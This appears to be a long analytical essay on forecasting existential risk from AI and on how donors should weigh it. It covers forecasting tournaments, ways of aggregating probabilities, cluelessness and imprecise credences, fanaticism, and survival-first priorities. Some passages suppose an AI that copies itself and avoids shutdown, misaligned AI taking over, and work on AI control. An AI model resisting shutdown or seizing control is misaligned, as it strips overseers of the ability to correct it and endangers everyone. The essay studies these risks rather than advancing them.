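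On AI, the teams mostly argued about whether advanced systems would arrive in time and whether they would have any workable way to kill everyone. Doubters said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once.

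FRI rewarded participants for being persuasive, yet few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

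The format may be partly to blame. In comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe slow written exchanges among a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one remembers waiting more than a week for feedback. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters.

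Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted others' answers, don't settle which group to trust. Participants with the best scores gave lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. The superforecasters scored better because they were good at predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small circle and talk to each other a lot.

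### A second attempt to find the disagreement

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people, one topic and video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. FRI recruited them because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than among forecasters generally. FRI found many of the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project.

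During the project, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

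Participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their estimates for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that settling one of the top cruxes would, on average, close about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups.

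The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to one of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. The set included extinction and severe declines in population or wellbeing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to fund this year.

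### What the record on AI progress can settle

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. On average, across this question and three about language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

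The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. They expected too much progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checks 18 months of predictions and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

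Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, show how large the errors became. In December 2024, the median estimate from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve such a problem until about 2054. Experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Scott Alexander, 2026). That September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes.

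There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, although forecasters were off by 20 points on a cybersecurity benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised that figure to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits the sceptics' view that the world changes slowly even when technology advances quickly.

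A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much beliefs about when AGI will arrive should affect anyone's probability of catastrophe. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters raised their probability of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who learned that they had been completely wrong about AGI would therefore be about four times as worried, but would still give half the experts' original probability. AGI by 2030 might alarm them more than AGI by 2070, but a fourfold increase would close little of the gap in the follow-up, where the two groups finished about 170-fold apart.

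The remaining disagreement is about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether they could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Mathematics scores provide little evidence on these questions. A finding like the one in the METR question would provide more, because it concerns what a system does when people try to stop it.

The correlations that FRI measured between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Forecasters who accurately predicted progress on AI benchmarks therefore deserve some trust about timelines, but the data are no reason to trust them more than others about extinction. The result also weakens the case for deferring to superforecasters, which rested on their short-range record. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, had already listed superforecasters' imperfect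 fit for long-term questions as an obstacle. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but the questions about 2100 will resolve too late to guide today's donors.

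### Expert views in 2026

FRI now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the same kind of catastrophe as in the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause one:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
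|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lower figure in the bottom row doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022, when they gave 12%. FRI asked different people, and the 2022 group included an unusually high share of effective altruists.

People who work on existential risk give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than AI researchers do. In February 2026, 59 of them who were due to attend a meeting on the subject gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. They had mostly chosen this work because they thought the risk was high, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Grace and colleagues' large survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, had a median of about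 5% for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Why the figures don't line up

The 2% and the 25% are probabilities of different outcomes. Disempowerment could include a future in which AIs hold all the power and people live comfortably under them, which would not count in a question about deaths. One respondent to the February poll put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment a significant possibility. FRI also changed its definitions between projects. In the tournament, a population of 6,000 would not have counted as extinction. The follow-up counted both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which Matthews (2024) explains in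 Vox as a population under 1 million, or a world economy under $1 trillion a year, lasting a million years or more.

The same event can also count under more than one risk. If someone uses AI to design a plague, the deaths belong under both AI and biosecurity, and a donor who adds the two risks together counts them twice. If such overlaps are common, a grant for vaccines or disease surveillance also partly addresses AI risk. Experts on the 2026 panel disagreed about how common they are. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the remaining dangers large and separate. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

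Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Nobody has built AGI before, so they must first decide which events count as similar. The sceptics in the follow-up started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which helped drive large mammals extinct on most continents. These starting points lead to estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

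The form of the question also affects people's estimates. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee thought the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested that. Karger says researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities.

The combined probability also depends on the averaging method. The follow-up groups ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.5%. A donor who has no reason to prefer either group could therefore reach an estimate about 6.5 times as high with the first method as with the second. Some philosophers would use a range here instead of a single number.

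### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

A forecaster who has no base rate can multiply the probabilities of successive stages, as Vinding did with Gloor's scenario. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building AI systems capable of seeking power would become possible and affordable by 2070. Assuming at each stage that the earlier ones had happened, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to deploy such systems, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The product of these four figures is about 14%, and including his remaining steps gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe.

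Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen. If each has a probability of 0.7, the chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or 17%

If each has a probability of 0.9, it is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Few people can tell whether they are 70% or 90% sure of something that has never happened.

Splitting a scenario into steps often makes the estimate too low. People easily forget that each number should be the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have occurred. If each of five steps looks 70% likely in isolation, but each of the last four is 90% likely once the earlier ones have occurred, the chance of catastrophe is 46%. Multiplying five 0.7s gives 17%, which is almost two-thirds too low. A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. If two independent routes each have a 17% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that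 at least one does is 31%.

The same method can raise the estimate if the forecaster divides survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues points out that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". Suppose it requires five, each with a probability of 0.7. Humanity then has a 17% chance of surviving, so the risk of catastrophe is 83%. At 0.9 each, the risk is 41%. If catastrophe instead required five steps at 0.7 each, the risk would be 17%.

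The concerned group was more willing than the sceptics to trust arguments with many steps, perhaps because of what it was predicting rather than its temperament. As another reader suggests, anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to precedent.

### The level of a risk and the change that money buys

Even if everyone agreed that the risk of AI catastrophe was 10%, a donor would still need to know how much the next dollar lowers it. If that dollar removes a fraction f of a risk r, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by r × f. Forecasters have put a great deal of effort into estimating r and very little into estimating f.

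In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe by FRI's definition kills at least 800 million. If a $1 billion AI-risk programme lowers the probability of such a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Malaria nets are cheaper, at $3,000 to $5,000 a life. If the programme lowers the probability by 0.1 points, it costs $1,250 a life and is cheaper than nets. This comparison leaves out future generations, and its result depends on which reduction the money would achieve, which no forecast in the tournament can settle.

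The level of risk still matters, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the superforecasters' 2.13% and less than a hundredth of the experts' 12%, so it is more plausible if the experts are right. If f were the same for everyone, a person who put the risk at 20% should value the work about 170 times as highly as a person who put it at 0.12%.

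But f probably isn't the same. Someone may think the risk is high because making AI safe looks extremely hard, in which case a dollar removes very little of it. Someone else may think the risk is low because governments and companies will fix most of the problems anyway, which also leaves little for a donor to do.

The tournament's participants did not set priorities by probability alone. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among work on different existential risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put extinction from AI below 1%. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. In the final survey, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and put AI second. Hadshar and FRI suggest that the superforecasters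 thought AI was underfunded at the margin, which is the neglectedness argument. These answers rank the causes but don't show how much the money would lower each risk. Economic models, such as Charles Jones's model of national spending, also need that figure.

Asking forecasters for f directly is harder than it sounds because, as Alexander describes, conditional and causal forecasts can differ. A conditional forecast might give the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 if spending on AI safety doubles. But spending might double because something frightening had just happened, so forecasters could reasonably give a higher probability than they would without the extra money, even if every dollar helped. A donor needs a causal forecast of what the money would change with everything else held the same.

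AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. One proposal is to have them work through many combinations of background conditions to isolate the effect of a single change. At least one company is trying something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. FRI is testing the idea on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

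## The argument that long-run effects cannot be compared

A reliable estimate of how much a grant lowers the risk of AI catastrophe would still leave out most of the grant's effects. Those effects continue for as long as there is anyone to affect, and a donor can foresee hardly any of them. Some philosophers conclude that we often have no justified view on whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall, which they call cluelessness. If they are right, a donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live may have no best way to divide a budget, however good the forecasts become.

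### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and their descendants do then depends partly on the crossing.

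Greaves rejects the idea that such effects fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the crossing grows with each generation. The actual effects don't cancel out either. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 above or below zero.

The effects do cancel in expectation. Helping might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping would. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a report that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the report is true, the rescue turned out terribly, but Kühberger had no reason to expect worse from saving this child than from saving any other. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

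Greaves's solution relies on giving equal credence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, and that rule contradicts itself if people apply it without restriction. Someone who knows only that a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf could put the probability that the book is red at 1/2, because it is either red or not, or at 1/10, because there are ten colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted rule fails, and that medical statistics already depends on restricted versions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases breaks down and that the problem is worse than she believes.

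In complex cases, a donor has reasons to expect one option's long-run effects to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets, which save children and so affect the size of the population. There are serious arguments that the world is overpopulated and serious arguments that it is underpopulated. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

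Mogensen shows that the evidence is far from settling what saving children's lives does in the long run. The Gates Foundation holds that it will make populations smaller, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Some studies support this, while others find that births fall by less than the number of deaths averted. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of extinction, and that could matter more than all the children bednets save.

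Mogensen compares the nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on each treat for a critically ill child. He concludes that someone who cares only about the total good need not prefer the nets to the treats. He expects the same conclusion to hold for efforts to prevent extinction, including work on AI, because nobody has good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aims.

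### Ranges instead of single probabilities

In standard decision theory, the donor assigns one probability to each outcome and calculates each option's expected value. Greaves and Mogensen consider imprecise probabilities instead. The donor keeps every set of probabilities that is reasonable given the evidence, and calculates each option's expected value under each set.

Suppose the evidence about a grant for AI-risk research is consistent with any estimate from a 2-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction to a 3-in-a-million decrease. With 8 billion people alive, the grant's expected effect is between 16,000 lives lost and 24,000 lives saved. Spending the same money on bed nets would certainly save 100 lives. The grant is much better than the nets on some of these estimates and much worse on others, so neither option is better overall.

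The grant and the nets aren't equally good, either. If they were, nets that saved 101 lives would be better than the grant, but even nets that saved 20,000 would still fall inside the grant's range. A grant with a wide range can still be better than the nets. If it lowered the risk by between 1 and 3 in a million, it would save 8,000 to 24,000 lives and beat the nets on every credence. It would do so as long as its lowest estimate was above 0.0125 in a million, the reduction that saves 100 lives.

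Philosophers disagree about what a donor may do when credences conflict. The main rules give these answers in the example:

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | An option is permissible unless another beats it on every credence | Both are permissible |
| Liberal | An option is permissible if it is best on at least one credence | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | An option is permissible only if nothing beats it on any credence | Neither is permissible |
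| Supervaluational | The answer is settled only where all the credences agree | It is indeterminate which is permissible |
| Maxmin | Choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value | Buy the nets |

All of these rules have drawbacks. Mogensen thinks maximality is at least too plausible to rule out, but he describes a problem for it that the philosopher Adam Elga devised. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the claim's probability could be anything from 10% to 90%, each bet might lose money in expectation, so maximality lets someone refuse both. Maxmin avoids this problem, but a donor who follows it must act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

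Maximality and the liberal rule can give different answers when there are three options. Suppose the donor has only two sets of credences and could also fund a rival AI project. On the first set, the original grant saves 24,000 lives and the rival loses 16,000. On the second, the figures are reversed. The nets are not the best option on either set, so the liberal rule forbids them, but maximality allows them because neither project beats them on both sets. But tossing a coin to choose between the projects saves 4,000 lives in expectation on both sets, which is more than the nets save.

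Elliott Thornley won a competition for critiques of cluelessness with this kind of argument (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). One judge replied that being best on one set of credences is weak support for an option that may look terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under maximality one dissenting credence can overturn the agreement of all the rest. He proposed degrees of preference. According to *Results*, one of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The AI grant has a midpoint of 4,000 and a half-width of 20,000, so it beats the nets by (4,000 − 100) ÷ 20,000, or about 0.2. A score above 1 would mean that the ranges didn't overlap. Vinding's proposal distinguishes a weak case from no case, which maximality doesn't, but using it requires knowing where the ranges end.

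The choice of range is a difficulty for every rule in the table. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges, which were supposed to be less arbitrary than single numbers, face the same charge of arbitrariness. In the example, no evidence fixes the low end at −2 in a million. If it were +0.1 in a million, the grant would save at least 800 lives and the conflict would disappear.

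### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The range from −2 to +3 at least concerns a known outcome. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody has thought of many of the important outcomes, and that people picture the others too vaguely to assign them a value. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe.

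Forecasters often handle such gaps with a catch-all category for everything they have missed. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can estimate its value. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might help a dangerous AI take over by making people sympathize with it. The campaigner should perhaps expect more bad surprises like this, but how many more depends on why they noticed this one first. People who like to act may notice mostly reasons for acting, and what they notice also depends on their friends and reading.

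DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, techniques for preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. Work on these techniques could make AI companies complacent, or affect the chance of a war fought with new weapons. He estimates that it changes the probability of a future run by rogue AIs by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the probability of one run by benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1. The work is good or bad overall depending on which figures one picks from these ranges. He says he pulled the ranges "out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ones.

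Each range includes zero from the start, so the numbers illustrate his conclusion but don't support it. The historical evidence is stronger. Someone who had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human aims might have sped up AI development to protect humanity from other dangers. Learning of that problem could then have led them to judge the plan harmful. Donors whose judgment of a plan has reversed in this way should expect it to happen again.

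William MacAskill responds to worries about unforeseeable effects by arguing that the good and bad ones cancel in expectation, as in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni (2026) answers in his own *Cluelessness* that each new discovery should change what we expect of the remaining unknowns, so they can't always balance exactly. One commenter thought this was good news, because a donor who knows which way the estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the information supports corrections in several directions and doesn't show what the overall correction should be.

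### Whether influence washes out

Other sceptics accept precise probabilities but doubt that anyone's influence lasts. Forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, and few people are known to have correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), asks whether this defeats longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.

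He concentrates on attempts to move the world into a better state that will last. The better state has to be much better than the alternative, people have to be able to make it more likely, and it has to persist. The alternative must also be one that would have persisted, because preventing a dictatorship does little for the far future if the dictatorship would have collapsed within ten years anyway.

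The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes two models. In the steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the cubic growth model, humanity settles other star systems, and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time as settlers spread in every direction.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why persistence matters so much. Suppose a programme raises the probability of long-term survival by one in a trillion, and that a surviving civilisation enjoys 10 billion healthy years of life annually. Each year, there is a probability r that some event wipes out the difference the programme made, so the difference lasts 1/r years on average. In a steady state, the expected gain is

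(1 ÷ 1 trillion) × 10 billion ÷ r = 0.01 ÷ r healthy years

If a health programme would provide 10,000 healthy years for the same money, the long-term programme is better only when r is below one in a million. Halving r doubles the long-term programme's gain. With cubic growth, the gain is proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r multiplies it by sixteen.

Tarsney deliberately chose empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism and still found that the case for it looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible views of the world, however, that case depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

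For example, a donor considering the same invented programme might be 99% sure that r is one in a thousand, in which case the programme yields only 10 healthy years. The donor thinks there is a 1% chance that r is one in a billion, in which case it yields 10 million. The expected gain is about 100,000 healthy years, ten times that of the health programme, and almost all of it comes from the scenario that the donor thinks is only 1% likely.

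Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could lock in values and institutions, which could keep r low. That would answer the wash-out objection, but it would also make mistakes permanent. A donor would still need some reason to think the grant makes a good lock-in more likely than a bad one.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that high estimates of existential risk can make reducing it less urgent. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, a civilisation that survives this century will probably not last much longer, so saving it achieves less.

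Suppose each century that civilisation survives has value v, and civilisation faces the same risk r of ending in every century. The expected value of surviving the present century, including the value of that century itself, is then v/r. This is 5v if the risk is 20% and 100v if it is 1%. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains 0.05v in the first case and v in the second. Even eliminating this century's risk gains r × v/r = v, the value of exactly one century, whatever r is.

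The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, we have acquired the power to destroy ourselves before learning to control it, but the danger will fall sharply if we get through the next few centuries. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% if the risk later drops to 0.1% a century.

| How long the risk stays at 20% a century | Gain, in centuries' worth of value |
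|---|---|
| Forever | 0.05 |
| 20 centuries | 0.19 |
| 5 centuries | 4.1 |
| This century only | 10 |

The reply succeeds only if the danger falls far and soon. Thorstad doubts there are good grounds for expecting this. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but much less from a hostile superintelligence that could follow the settlers. AI itself is a better reason for hope, since a superintelligence with good goals might prevent most later catastrophes, but this assumes that AGI turns out well and stays that way.

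A donor doesn't have to be convinced that the table's last row is right. Giving it a 10% credence and the first row 90% yields an expected gain of about one century, roughly 20 times the gain if the danger is permanent. But this calculation, like Tarsney's, uses precise credences, which believers in complex cluelessness say we lack. Even if the danger is permanent, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million people alive today. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the case that the work has astronomical value much more than the case that it helps people alive today.

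### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any certain good, however large, is worse than a tiny probability of something good enough. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for this view. One of its arguments starts from the premise that it seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize. If each such trade is an improvement, then so is a long enough series of them, which ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

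Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explore the same kind of sequence in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). Suppose each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by a thousandth of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the chance has fallen from certainty to about 1 in 22,000. Someone who always trades eventually risks everything for almost no chance of success, while someone who stops must at some point turn down an arbitrarily greater prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that a series of improvements is itself an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every answer has unpalatable consequences.

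Most of the estimates in the last section put the probability of AI catastrophe far too high to ignore on these grounds, but the probability that a single grant prevents one can be much lower. If each of 10,000 grants had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, together they would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Yet donors who ignored chances that small would consider each grant worthless. A cut-off therefore makes more sense for the whole effort than for each grant. On most forecasters' estimates, it would then exclude few AI projects, though it might still exclude the far-future payoffs in Tarsney's models.

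### Best guesses and forced choices

Many critics think it is a mistake to use ranges at all. The AI grant might do harm, but the middle of its range is 4,000 lives saved, forty times as many as the nets save. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that people beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and that similar reasoning should make their guesses about the best actions better than nothing. A slight advantage over chance is enough to guide someone who maximises expected value.

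DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence of even a slight advantage on questions about the whole future, and that biases in which possibilities people think of may outweigh any skill that carries over. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament support some of his caution, though they don't make a careful guess worthless.

Greaves and MacAskill have argued elsewhere that the range shouldn't extend so low. They doubt that any reasonable set of credences includes an estimate as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk, or one life per $100,000. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, think this is far too confident, because efforts to prevent catastrophe can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on dangerous pathogens might help someone build a weapon. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, ruling out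 an estimate that low doesn't settle the comparison with nets, which save 20 to 33 times as many lives per dollar.

Another common reply is that a donor can't avoid choosing. Leaving the money in a bank has long-run effects too, and the writer Nate Soares says that people who have to act must turn their uncertainty into a decision, however uncomfortable that is. DiGiovanni accepts that we must choose, but says this gives us no reason to choose one option over the other. He seems right, though maximality still allows donors to act on a best guess. They can fund AI-risk research because they think it probably helps, but they can't say that donors who buy nets are making a mistake.

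Greaves raises a difficulty for her own argument. Choosing a career, having children and going to war also involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet most people don't feel paralysed by this. Either donors should also accept some arbitrariness, or something else explains their unease. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday decisions we understand the relevant causes and effects far better and can draw on a record of success. This is plausible for choosing a career, but much less so for going to war.

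Mogensen is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives due weight to the long term and accounts for how deep the uncertainty is. The 2026 competition attracted 76 essays, and the judges reported that none had significantly changed their minds. But all three judges had written in defence of some version of the argument, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument withstood the essays.

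A donor could also stop counting future generations, but this wouldn't settle whether the grant does more good than harm if it is as likely to backfire as the range of −16,000 to +24,000 allows. That range already counts only people alive today. Preventing the deaths of 8 billion living people would be worth a great deal even if nobody came after them, and Charles Jones's estimate of how much a country should spend counts only that benefit. Looking only a few decades ahead does give donors a better chance of finding out whether the work lowers the risk, and so of raising the bottom of the range.

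### Which comparisons survive

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a principled way to set aside the effects that leave us clueless. In their example, nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and a treat is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the treat, and anything from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets. In total, the treat is worth 6 and the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so the two can't be ranked. If future generations are bracketed out, the nets are better, with a value of 10 compared with 1 for the treat.

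On this approach, donors can still compare health charities with each other, and they can compare health with animal welfare if they can decide how to weigh people against animals. They can also include AI-risk research in the comparison, but only on the basis of effects they can judge. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness* expects that it would be hard for AI-risk research to beat the best animal-welfare work on those effects alone.

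Bracketing has its own problems. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so Kollin and colleagues have to add a rule for sequences of choices to prevent anyone from exploiting this cycle. DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, also objects that the way donors group effects before bracketing them seems arbitrary.

Some options can be compared without bracketing, because one option is better than another if it does better on every set of credences. Suppose two AI grants would have identical effects on extinction risk, but one also saves 100 people from malaria. Their ranges, −16,000 to +24,000 and −15,900 to +24,100, overlap almost completely, but the second grant is better on every set of credences. Getting twice as much AI-risk research for the same price is not a clear improvement, because it widens the range to between −32,000 and +48,000 and is worse on every set of credences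 on which the research does harm.

Gloor's comparison between futures with and without AGI fails for the same reason if reasonable people can't rule out that AI-risk work backfires. Making the stakes 1,000 times larger also makes the possible harm that much larger. DiGiovanni thinks that probably no two real actions can currently be compared by their total effects. He points out that donors would still have reasons to be honest and compassionate that don't depend on those totals. People who are unsure whether he is right can give his view partial weight, and Rethink Priorities' model for dividing money across causes allows this.

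## Preventing catastrophe against improving the futures that survive

Donors who think they can compare long-run effects, at least roughly, still have to choose between trying to prevent existential catastrophes and trying to make the future better if none occurs. Longtermists have mostly chosen prevention. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this focus is too narrow. If they are right, some of the money now spent on stopping AI takeover should go to work on questions such as who controls AI and what rights AI systems should have.

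### Maxipok and the case for survival first

They argue against Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, though he had earlier called minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for some utilitarians.

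Andreas Mogensen gave the main argument for putting survival first in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on the EA Forum. Mogensen argued that "extinction is forever," while the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions are much more likely to fade. The one exception was lock-in, an event that fixes values or institutions more or less permanently.

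Survival is also easier to agree on. Hardly anyone wants to die in a pandemic, so people with very different ideas about the far future can support the same precautions. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on whose values should govern other star systems.

If humanity survives, later generations can also improve the future they inherit. A civilisation with bad laws can repeal them, and its members will probably know more about ethics and technology than we do. On this view, we only need to make sure that people survive who can work out what an excellent future looks like.

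All of this is persuasive as long as later generations remain free to fix our mistakes, but MacAskill and Assadi think those generations may not have that freedom.

### When saving the world makes it worse

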